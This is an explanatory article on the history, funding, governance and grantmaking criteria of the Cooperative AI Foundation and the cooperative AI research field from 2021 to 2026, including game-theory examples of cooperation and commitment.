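# The Cooperative AI Foundation and the growth of cooperative AI research, 2021–2026

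## What cooperative AI is and how the foundation began

Cooperative AI is research on how artificial intelligence can help agents, whether people, organisations or machines, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that pays for this research and runs events for researchers. A group of AI researchers and social scientists outlined the field in 2020 and announced the foundation in May 2021, with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit.

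Biologists, economists and political scientists were asking why agents who could all gain by working together so often fail to do so long before the term "cooperative AI" existed. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) took up that question in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, defining a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

### Cooperation problems and mixed motives

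Suppose two countries have agreed to share medical supplies during an epidemic. When the epidemic comes, each can share its supplies or hoard them. The payoffs below are those Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and the second is country B's.

| | B shares | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
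| **A hoards** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 1.5 by hoarding and only 1 by sharing. If B hoards, A gets 0 by hoarding and −0.5 by sharing. Whatever B does, A gains half a point by hoarding, and the same is true for B. Both countries therefore hoard and get 0, although both would have got 1 by sharing. Each has chosen correctly, given that it cannot rely on the other.

One way out is for A to bind itself to share if and only if B shares. B then chooses between getting 1 and getting 0, so it shares. Another is repetition. Suppose the countries face one epidemic after another and A plays "tit-for-tat", sharing the first time and then copying whatever B did last. If B hoards once and then goes back to sharing, it gains 0.5 now but loses 1.5 in the next round, when A hoards in return. B therefore does better to keep sharing as long as it values the next round at least a third as much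 as the present one.

Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting because the two countries' interests partly agree (both prefer 1, 1 to 0, 0) and partly conflict (each would most like to hoard alone). Mixed-motive settings fall between pure common interest, where anything that helps one agent helps the others, and pure conflict, as in chess, where cooperation is impossible. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest.

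AI research had won much of its fame in games of pure conflict such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this emphasis on conflict by sorting multi-agent papers with keywords and counting citations between the groups. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The keyword method is a rough proxy, as they acknowledge, but the gap is wide enough to support the claim that these two fields lean more toward conflict than the others.

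*Cooperative intelligence* is the set of skills that gets agents out of such traps. Dafoe and colleagues group what is needed under four headings, and self-driving cars supply an example of each:

- **Understanding:** the car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication:** it should be able to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- **Commitment:** another driver may let it cross a lane only if it can credibly promise not to stay there.
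- **Institutions:** these are rules for the whole population of drivers, such as congestion charges, more than a skill of any one car.

The term "cooperative AI" has never been precisely defined. On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation refers to the skills required for promoting cooperation and says that defining them fully will take further research. Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* reproduces the foundation's legal objects, which cover "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation". Both wordings leave the foundation wide discretion over what counts as cooperative AI.

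Cooperative AI also differs from AI alignment, which outsiders easily confuse it with. An AI agent normally acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation it works for. Alignment research tries to give the agent the same goals as its principal, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem. Cooperative AI takes the agents' goals as given and deals with the "horizontal" problem between several principals. The table illustrates the difference. If each country handed its decision to a perfectly obedient AI system and nothing else changed, both systems would hoard.

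### Two kinds of agent

Seven of the paper's eight authors had an affiliation with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they wrote as specialists in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* puts several such learners in a shared environment. Learning is harder there because the best behaviour for each agent keeps changing as the others learn. It also reproduces the epidemic problem, because two simple learners that each receive only their own reward will tend to settle on hoarding. The authors therefore wanted new training environments where agents need cooperative skills to succeed and can learn them, and where researchers can measure the results.

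A *language-model agent* is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) set up to act over many steps towards a goal, with tools or in conversation. Researchers can describe a game to such an agent in words and observe how it plays, without having to train it on the game from scratch. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes one project that used this approach. Aron Vallinder, mentored by Edward Hughes, studied the conditions under which stable norms of cooperation evolve in populations of language-model agents. The agents played coordination games, as well as public goods games in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot.

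### From a paper to a charity

The first draft of the founding paper dates from August 2019. In June 2020 a statement of the same ideas went to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Thore Graepel of DeepMind and Allan Dafoe of Oxford presented "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" at the workshop on 12 December 2020, according to the schedule in NeurIPS's *Workshop* (2020). The paper's public draft is dated 15 December.

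The paper mainly calls for building a field. Work on cooperation already existed in multi-agent systems, game theory, human-machine interaction and language processing, and the paper proposes more than an umbrella term for it. It describes the field as a bet that people in these areas would have productive conversations if they had a common goal, a shared vocabulary and occasions to meet, and would not have them otherwise. It asks for a precise scope, so that "Cooperative AI" does not blur into "trustworthy AI" or "beneficial AI". It also argues for starting early, because cooperation rests on conventions, precedents and protocols that are hard to change once settled, and the first widely used AI systems might lock in bad ones.

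They also wrote several pages on how their own programme could do harm. Agents that cooperate well with each other can harm outsiders, as when firms' pricing algorithms collude. Many of the skills that help agents cooperate are *dual-use*, meaning they can also do harm. The ability to make credible promises, for example, also lets an agent make credible threats. And cooperation often depends on punishment, so it may be hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish.

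The authors counter with the hypothesis that large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. They reason that cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, whereas harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out when everyone has them, as when all chess players improve together, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also cite biological and human history, in which larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. Much of this argument depends on the gains being broadly distributed, because gains in coercive skill do not cancel out if one company or government acquires them well before the rest. The authors concede that the argument depends on social context, and they leave the question open.

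The second founding document reached a much wider audience. On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published a commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", by Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarises its argument that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them, and that systems that engage badly with people could seriously damage personal and social relationships. Dafoe and his co-authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The case for a dedicated funder rests mostly on that premise, because if cooperative skill came with general ability, there would be little reason to pay for it separately.

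Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a weekly newsletter on AI alignment, was an early reader of the commentary who accepted its goals but questioned its method. He sorted its proposals into cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and between people with AI's help. He expected all three to do good and felt best about the last. But he found the emphasis on multi-agent reinforcement learning "plausible but not obvious" and suggested that it might be better to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative using human judgments. His suggestion seems to have held up, judging by how much of the foundation's recent seminar programme concerns language-model agents.

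The commentary also announced the foundation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, wrote in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". Dafoe directed the centre, so this is close to a founder's own account. It is believable, since he was first author of both documents and two of his co-authors on the commentary joined him on the foundation's board. Researchers still cite the two together, as in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

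The foundation was then incorporated as a company on 30 June 2021 and dropped "Ltd" from its name on 8 July, according to the filing history in Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*. It filed a statement of its objects in late November 2022 and new articles of association in early December. According to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, it became a registered charity, number 1201294, on 12 December 2022, about seventeen months after its incorporation.

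### The five founding trustees

The Cooperative AI Foundation first described itself publicly as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with a "prospective" board of five. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* dates the appointments of Dafoe and Hadfield to 30 June 2021, the day the foundation was incorporated.

**Allan Dafoe** led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. He had previously been a professor at Yale and had worked on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He later moved to DeepMind.

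Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, gave cooperation a larger role in her research than the founding paper did. In a 2022 talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, she argued that cooperative intelligence is the core of human intelligence, and that it centres on the ability to understand a group's rules and help maintain them.

**Eric Horvitz** was chief scientific officer at Microsoft. He, Dafoe and Hadfield were the three trustees who had signed the *Nature* commentary.

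**Dario Amodei** had recently left OpenAI, where as vice president of research he had led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. On 28 May 2021, about three weeks after the commentary, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, with Amodei as chief executive. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that the investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss nonprofit that was also backing the foundation.

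Ruairi Donnelly represented the funder, the Swiss nonprofit he had co-founded, on the board. He had been one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and became chief of staff of its sister company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when it launched in 2019. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, summarising a newspaper report, describes how he directed part of his salary to the nonprofit in FTX's digital tokens, which it later sold for millions of dollars. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer replies that the tokens were unpaid wages and never FTX's property, and that nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct.

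Two of the five were connected to the funder from the beginning. Donnelly had co-founded it, and Amodei headed a company it had invested in.

### The founding mission and the first promises

The founders gave the organisation a one-sentence mission, which was to back research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, for "the benefit of all of humanity". It does not mention risk or safety, although the 2020 paper had discussed misuse at length.

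To serve this mission, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it would make grants for research that was "important, tractable, and neglected", including basic tools for the field such as benchmark environments and ways to measure cooperative success. Its grantmaking would also include scholarships for young researchers. The foundation intended to continue holding workshops at NeurIPS and other major AI conferences, but said only that it would "explore" prizes and tournaments.

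The foundation quickly kept its remaining promise, a series of online seminars, well before it became a registered charity. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke and Oxford, gave the first talk on 20 January 2022, on why AI agents may cooperate better if they do not resemble people. The website lists seven talks between January and May 2022 and then none until June 2025, when Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, spoke about the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact.

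## Who pays for the foundation and who governs it

Nearly all of the foundation's money comes from the Swiss nonprofit that committed $15 million in 2021. That nonprofit pays in yearly instalments, and someone connected with it has sat on the foundation's board from the start.

### Commitment, endowment and income

A *commitment* is a donor's promise to pay over several years. An *endowment* is capital that a charity already owns and normally invests to fund its work from the returns. A charity with a $15 million endowment could spend around $600,000 a year (4%) indefinitely, even if the donor stopped supporting it. It can spend several times as much each year with a $15 million commitment, but only while the donor keeps paying.

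In November 2026 a page on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website still described the same money as a "$15 million philanthropic commitment" near the top and a "philanthropic endowment" further down. Only "commitment" is accurate. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* lists no endowment income for any year from 2022 to 2024. The foundation does not invest its reserves, although the Charity Commission lists an investment policy among those it has adopted. The foundation ended 2024 with £3.96 million in the bank, none of it in interest-bearing accounts. At 4% interest that balance would have earned about £160,000 a year, roughly two-fifths of what the foundation spent on staff in 2024.

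The Cooperative AI Foundation receives its funding in what its trustees call tranches. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* records £1,948,409 as that year's share of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. The 2024 report records $3.0 million as the year's share of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures.

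These are almost certainly the same commitment. Polaris and Macroscopic are successive names of one organisation, and the exchange rate explains the difference between the two totals. The foundation recorded £2,360,012 in donated grants in 2024. If all of that came from the $3.0 million tranche, the exchange rate was $1.27 to the pound, which makes £8.95 million worth $11.4 million.

The four-year commitment is still $3.6 million short of the $15 million announced in 2021, and the trustees did not explain the difference in either year's accounts. The foundation may have received some of this money before the four years began, to cover its first grants and running costs. The $3 million that the funder promised directly to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021 would account for most of the gap if it were part of the $15 million, but EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on an effective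 altruism discussion site, lists the two separately.

The trustees did not say which four years the commitment covers either. If the first year was 2022, the instalments up to the end of 2024 came to £6.7 million, and about £2.2 million remained for 2025. If it was 2023, about £4.6 million remained for 2025 and 2026 together. The commitment therefore expires by the end of 2026, unless the funder has renewed it.

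### Income and spending, 2022–2024

| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,423,943 | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
| Spending | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
| Grants | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Staff costs | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Events | £1,622 | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Grants as share of spending | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Reserves at year end | £2,459,138 | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |
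| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The 2022 column covers only six months. The foundation's first accounts ran to 30 June 2022, and it then shortened its next accounting period to end that December, according to Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation (13485176)*. The charity register lists the half-year figures under "31/12/2022" with no note of the shorter period, which makes the rise in spending from 2022 to 2023 look about twice as steep as it was. The table stops at 2024, but the foundation has also filed accounts for 2025, according to a listing of UK company data.

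Donated grants made up 99.7% of the foundation's income in 2024. The remaining £8,165 was mostly event funding. The trustees named only one donor, Macroscopic.

Grants fell from 77% of spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024, even though the foundation had money for more. The trustees had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals", and the foundation recorded about two-thirds of that. It finished the year with a surplus of £636,290. Its staff costs more than doubled as it hired people to work on grants, events and policy.

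The grant share is also a poor measure of thrift, because the foundation spent much of the rest on its own charitable work. Grants and events together made up 84% of spending in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Exchange rates make the two years slightly harder to compare, because the foundation keeps its accounts in pounds but does some of its business in other currencies. It lost £75,637 on currency movements in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. Excluding these amounts, the grant share would have fallen from 80% to 58%.

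### Where the first grants went

The foundation announced its first grants well before it became a charity. In *Announcements*, on its early website, it promised $500,000 to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon under Vincent Conitzer and $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at Oxford. It dates the Carnegie Mellon grant to 2021–2025, yet the 2022 column shows only £12,750 in grant spending.

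Part of the explanation is that anything the foundation booked before July 2022 belongs to its previous accounts. The rest is probably due to how it records grants. It books an unconditional grant in full when it makes the offer, but a conditional grant only when the recipient has met the conditions.

The 2023 accounts list £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon, so its grant seems to have been at least partly conditional. That was a little under $400,000 at that year's exchange rates, which would leave about $100,000 for other years. Oxford is not on the 2023 or 2024 list of recipients, so the foundation most likely booked that grant before July 2022.

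The trustees described the whole £1,811,577 for 2023 as new grant approvals. If the Carnegie Mellon money belongs to the award announced in 2021, about a sixth of that total was not new, and new awards came to around £1.5 million. This would still be a large increase on any previous year.

### The funder and its three names

The funder began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, and was called Macroscopic Ventures by July 2025, when the trustees signed the 2024 accounts. Over the same period, it has described its aims more specifically. In 2021 it said it supported research on how to improve "the quality of life of future generations". As Polaris, it funded work on subjects including AI, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict.

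The EA Forum page on Macroscopic Ventures now lists its focus as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. It gives cooperative AI as an example of how to reduce the risk of conflict. The funder's profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, adds animal welfare to the list and puts its capacity at up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Its actual grants in 2025 came to around $30 million. The foundation's $3.0 million tranche for 2024 equals about a tenth of that, which makes it a significant grantee, though it relies on the funder far more than the reverse.

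Most of the funder's wealth came from FTX tokens that Donnelly donated out of his salary, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that $562,000 of his pay went toward 11.2 million tokens at 5 cents each, which were worth $11.2 million when public trading opened at $1. The nonprofit had about $200 million in assets by July 2022, so later gains must have far exceeded the tokens' opening value. It had also invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds.

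FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 was an early test of the funder's commitment, because the funder had an account frozen on the exchange. At the end of December 2022 the foundation had only £201,436 in the bank, because most of the income it had booked for the half-year had yet to arrive. The money did arrive, and a year later the foundation held £3.6 million in cash. The funder also provided the 2024 tranche.

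The funder also has ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with how advanced technology, and AI in particular, could cause suffering on a vast scale. It has given the group grants and now employs Jesse Clifton, who wrote the group's 2020 research agenda on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems.

Clifton's agenda and the founding paper of cooperative AI appeared in the same year and deal with many of the same problems, such as when an agent can make a credible commitment and why bargaining fails. Dafoe and his co-authors began with the joint gains that agents fail to reach, while Clifton began with the damage that AI systems could do by carrying out threats or fighting. Macroscopic's current focus on conflict is closer to Clifton's starting point.

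### Who decides on grants

The trustees set the foundation's strategy, appoint its executives, approve its main policies and decide on any spending above £200,000. They leave the rest of the management to the executives.

A Grantmaking Committee, which includes outside advisers, recommends which grant applications to approve or reject. The executives make the final decision on smaller grants and the trustees on larger ones. The threshold was £200,000 in the 2023 accounts and £50,000 in the 2024 accounts.

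Of the nine recipients of grants booked in 2023, three (Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard) were each due more than £200,000, and together they accounted for 55% of the money. Eight were each due more than £50,000, together over 99% of the money. If each recipient had a single grant, the executives would have decided on almost half the money under the old rule, but only one award of £10,000 under the new rule.

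A lower threshold lets the trustees supervise the staff more closely. It also gives every trustee, including the one who works for the funder, a vote on almost every sizeable research grant.

### A new board in 2025

The five founding trustees all remained on the board for almost four years. They planned to recruit new members in 2024, but the first did not join until May 2025. By early 2026, three of the founding trustees had left.

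| Trustee | On the board | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | 2021 to present | Google DeepMind; chair until 14 May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | 2021 to present | Johns Hopkins University; chair from 15 May 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 2021 to 1 March 2025 | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Ruairi Donnelly | 2021 to 6 June 2025 | Co-founder of the funder |
| Eric Horvitz | 2021 to late 2025 or January 2026 | Microsoft |
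| Audrey Tang | 15 May 2025 to present | Taiwan's cyber ambassador |
| Jesse Clifton | 6 June 2025 to present | Grantmaking officer at the funder |
| Thore Graepel | 2 October 2025 to present | Google DeepMind |

Horvitz was still a trustee when the board approved the 2024 accounts at the end of July 2025, but the Charity Commission's register no longer listed him in January 2026. The register and the foundation's website now list the same five names, although the register lists Tang as "Feng Tang".

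Clifton joined the board on the day Donnelly resigned, so the funder's link to it was unbroken. Donnelly had co-founded the funder, while Clifton works there as a grantmaker.

When Amodei left, the board lost its other link to the funder, which was through Anthropic. Google DeepMind's presence on the board grew over the same months. Dafoe already worked there, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, Graepel, a co-author of both founding documents, had recently returned to the company.

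Tang is the only current trustee whose career has been mainly in government. As Taiwan's first digital minister, Tang helped build Join, a website where citizens take part in policymaking. The foundation's *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* credits the site with changes to tax software and cancer treatment rules.

### From acting director to chief executive

In its first years the foundation had a very small staff and no permanent head. Its chief operating officer left in May 2023. The trustees then divided the leadership between Lewis Hammond, who had been acting executive director and became research director, and a new managing director, D. Norman, who started that November. The pay and pensions of the foundation's three senior staff totaled £192,898 in 2024.

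In spring 2026 the board decided that it wanted a single leader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, offered between £90,000 and £140,000. It explained that the foundation was seeking a chief executive because advanced AI had progressed much faster than expected, and the foundation's activities, research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change. The new chief executive would also be responsible for "building a diversified funding base".

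*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the foundation's CEO in October. Goebelbecker had worked on strategy for two years at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Her background is more in policy and management than in cooperation research, but Hammond, a specialist in that field, remains research director.

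### Dependence on one funder

This arrangement could limit the foundation's independence even without misconduct. A charity that gets over 99% of its income from one donor has good reason to avoid disappointing that donor. Even without instructions, staff may stop proposing projects they expect the donor to dislike. Clifton's position makes the pressure easier to imagine, since he votes on the foundation's larger grants and works for the organisation that will decide whether to keep paying for them.

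The funder's priorities are also narrower than the foundation's mission. Macroscopic values cooperative AI largely as a way to prevent catastrophic conflict, while the foundation promises to improve cooperation "for the benefit of all". A project on AI tools for public debate, for example, fits the mission well but would do little to stop two AI systems from carrying out threats against each other.

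Two steps by the trustees offer some reassurance that the board does not follow only its donor's priorities. In the 2024 accounts, they planned to look at what the foundation could add to work on AI for democratic participation. They had also just brought in Tang, who is known for such work.

The most useful legal safeguard is that all the foundation's funds are *unrestricted*. The funder has not reserved its money for particular topics or recipients, so the trustees may spend it on anything within the charity's objects. English charity law also requires trustees to act solely in the charity's interest, whoever employs them. Clifton has one vote in five. None of the trustees received pay or expenses in 2023 or 2024, and the auditors approved both years' accounts without reservation.

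Other safeguards are weaker than they look. The charity has conflict-of-interest policies, but such rules deal mainly with trustees who might profit from a charity's decisions. Macroscopic gives the foundation money and takes none from it, so a trustee who works there can influence grants without having the kind of conflict those rules catch most easily. The trustees also reported no related-party transactions for 2023 or 2024, when Donnelly sat on the board and the nonprofit he had co-founded supplied almost all the income. Accountants presumably did not class the funder as a related party. That category depends largely on formal control, so the absence of reported transactions is weak evidence about the funder's influence.

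The outside advisers are a partial counterweight, but cooperative AI is a small field and some of them have benefited from the foundation's grants. The advisers listed on its website include Conitzer, whose laboratory received the first grant, and Jakob Foerster, whose Oxford group Schroeder de Witt joined with the foundation's support. The trustees have not named the outside members of the Grantmaking Committee in the accounts, so it is hard to tell how much the people who recommend grants overlap with those who receive them.

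At the end of 2024, the foundation held enough money to continue at that year's rate of spending, grants included, for about nineteen months if the funder withdrew. This was eighteen times its official minimum reserve of three months' general operating costs, which the trustees put at about £150,000. The money it held is probably its best practical protection, and it exists partly because the foundation spent less on grants in 2024 than it had planned.

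Finding other donors would be a more lasting remedy. The foundation took a step in that direction in June 2026, when it announced a research fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government agency (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). However, the fund is for outside researchers and does not by itself pay the foundation's staff. Two of the foundation's five trustees also work at Google DeepMind. Goebelbecker still has to find donors for the foundation's own budget, and she took over with at most three months of the four-year commitment left.

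## What the foundation will fund, and how that changed

The Cooperative AI Foundation has money for a handful of research grants a year and gets hundreds of applications. It judges them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria that many philanthropic organisations use. It also applies a principle called *differential progress*, to avoid funding AI capabilities that could do as much harm as good.

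### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation explains how it reads each criterion.

- **Importance** is how much a line of research is likely to add to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. A result that excites game theorists can still rank low if it is unlikely to help anyone build more cooperative systems.
- **Neglectedness** is how unlikely the work is to happen without the foundation's help. If several research groups are racing to solve the same problem, the foundation sees little reason to pay one of them.
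- **Tractability** is how well the subject lends itself to progress, which is close to the usual academic meaning.

The neglectedness criterion concerns *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If reviewers could put a number on the value of a result, funding a project worth 10 that had a 90% chance of going ahead anyway would offer an expected gain of 1. Funding a project worth 4 with a 25% chance would offer an expected gain of 3, so it would be the better grant even though its result is worth less.

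Nobody has such numbers, and the foundation admits that neglectedness is often hard to judge. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, states as a rule of thumb that the foundation is unlikely to support research aimed at patents or commercially valuable results, because such work can usually get funding elsewhere.

The foundation prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would be unlikely without its support. It cannot yet check whether it has chosen well by that standard. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who runs its research grants, wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that many of the funded projects had not finished, so the foundation could report mainly on its activities and its reasons for expecting them to help.

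The long horizon also looks less suitable now that the Cooperative AI Foundation expects advanced agents to enter society much sooner than it once did. A funder can support basic theory when it has 20 years to wait for results, but with only three or four it needs tests and safeguards that developers can use soon.

In the 2025 call, the foundation turned its criteria into more practical guidance:

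- It gives low priority to problems in which all the agents share one objective, because it believes the most serious failures occur when objectives differ.
- It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person.
- It wants "AI for cooperation", which does not necessarily include helping people cooperate to build AI.
- It prefers work that could affect society on a very large scale, such as decision-making tools for whole populations or ways to avoid severe conflict involving AI.
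- It is wary of theory that rests on very restrictive assumptions, and of experiments that depend on features the next generation of systems may lack.

The foundation gives coordination between self-driving cars as its example of an application that is too narrow. Driving was one of the founding paper's everyday examples of cooperation in 2020, so the foundation's idea of an important problem had narrowed considerably since then.

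### Differential progress and the problem of commitment

Criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability do not rule out harmful research. A project to make AI systems better at manipulating each other might be neglected and tractable, and its proponents could argue that understanding other agents is a cooperative skill. To address this problem, Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at the foundation, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student, argued in a March 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar that the foundation should favour skills that reliably raise social welfare over skills that are "dangerously dual-use".

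The foundation adopted the idea of differential progress, which it defines as significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on capabilities that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others. Because the definition is relative, a project that advances both kinds of capability could still qualify if it advances the beneficial kind much more.

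The ability to make credible commitments is a hard case for this definition. In the example of the two countries that can share or hoard medical supplies, suppose country A can also blockade country B, which would lower A's payoff by 0.5 and B's by 2. If A cannot bind itself, B can ignore any threat of a blockade, because carrying it out would make A worse off. Once A can bind itself, it can make either a credible promise or a credible threat.

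| What happens | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot commit, and both hoard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A commits to share if and only if B shares, and B shares | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A commits to hoard, and to blockade B unless B shares; B gives in | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A makes the same threat, and B refuses | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

The ability to commit produces both the best total payoff and the worst. If A cares only about its own payoff and expects B to give in, it will choose the threat, which gives it a payoff of 1.5, over the promise, which gives it 1. B then ends up worse off than if A could not commit.

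In the third row, a successful threat raises the total payoff from 0 to 1, which is an improvement if social welfare is the sum of payoffs. The foundation's phrase "the benefit of all" suggests that it would not count this as an improvement, but its definition leaves open how much one party may lose for the sake of a larger total.

Differential progress helps with the easy cases. Grantmakers can use it to turn down a project that would only make agents more persuasive, and to favor one that measures how readily agents make threats. It helps much less with a general tool for commitment, because the tool's effect depends on what else the agents can do and what they want. To apply the definition, a grantmaker would have to know how often advanced agents will face situations that contain something like the blockade.

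A tool's design can sometimes separate the two uses. For example, a contract that binds the countries only if both sign it would make promises credible but not threats, because B would sign the agreement to share and refuse to sign the threat. This is only a partial solution, since A might find another way to bind itself or use its strength to press B into signing.

The foundation has since treated its own principle as an open research question. Its 2025 call invited work on how far differential development is possible, under *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, one of the call's two high-priority areas. The foundation said it was especially likely to fund measurements that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, and it soon made a grant to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure coercive capabilities. Clifton and Martin had called for rigorous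 definitions and measurements almost three years earlier. The foundation therefore adopted the principle well before it could apply it consistently.

### Would multi-agent research do more harm than good?

In November 2020, a month before the founding paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He rated ten fields by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and by how neglected they were and would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Four of the scores, each out of 10, show where he thought effort should go.

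| Field | Subject | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Making AI reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy "fleets" of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He also expected the field to keep growing whatever safety researchers did, because training among other agents gives an agent a steady supply of new challenges to learn from. An advance in the field might therefore make AI more capable in general.

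But Critch made an exception that covers much of what the foundation wants to fund. He thought the most helpful projects in the field were probably those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive environments, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. His score of 2 is therefore a stronger objection to funding the field indiscriminately than to funding the part the foundation prefers, where agents have different objectives.

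Readers of the essay disagreed about whether research on many agents needed a separate programme. One alignment researcher thought that if each AI system did what its user wanted, society could largely rely on existing institutions, since firms and governments would use AI much as individuals do, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. A commenter named Sammy Martin, presumably the later seminar speaker, replied that experiments might reveal a harmful form of coordination between AI systems early enough for governments to regulate it. In a later reply, Critch argued that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make society healthier, and may speed it towards a destructive outcome.

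The epidemic example partly supports Critch and Martin, because two perfectly obedient systems would still hoard. People face the same problem and have built courts, treaties and reputations to deal with it, so the case for separate research depends on whether those institutions will work for AI agents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Tilli argues that equivalent safeguards for AI agents are mostly not in place. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't establish how much of the solution has to come from AI research and how much from law.

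### Will companies do the work anyway?

Critch's forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would no longer be neglected by 2030 also raises a problem for the foundation's second criterion. Companies that sell AI agents have far more money than the foundation and want the agents to work well together.

The foundation argues that companies have good reason to solve only some multi-agent problems. A company that runs a team of agents gains directly when they stop getting in each other's way. It gains much less from preventing harm that its agents and a competitor's agents cause together, because it would pay for the prevention while others shared the benefit. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funding call that the foundation issued with several partners in 2026, therefore requires applicants to show "philanthropic fit", meaning some failure of markets, coordination or incentives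 that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This criterion is a more exact version of neglectedness and explains why the foundation prefers work on agents with different objectives.

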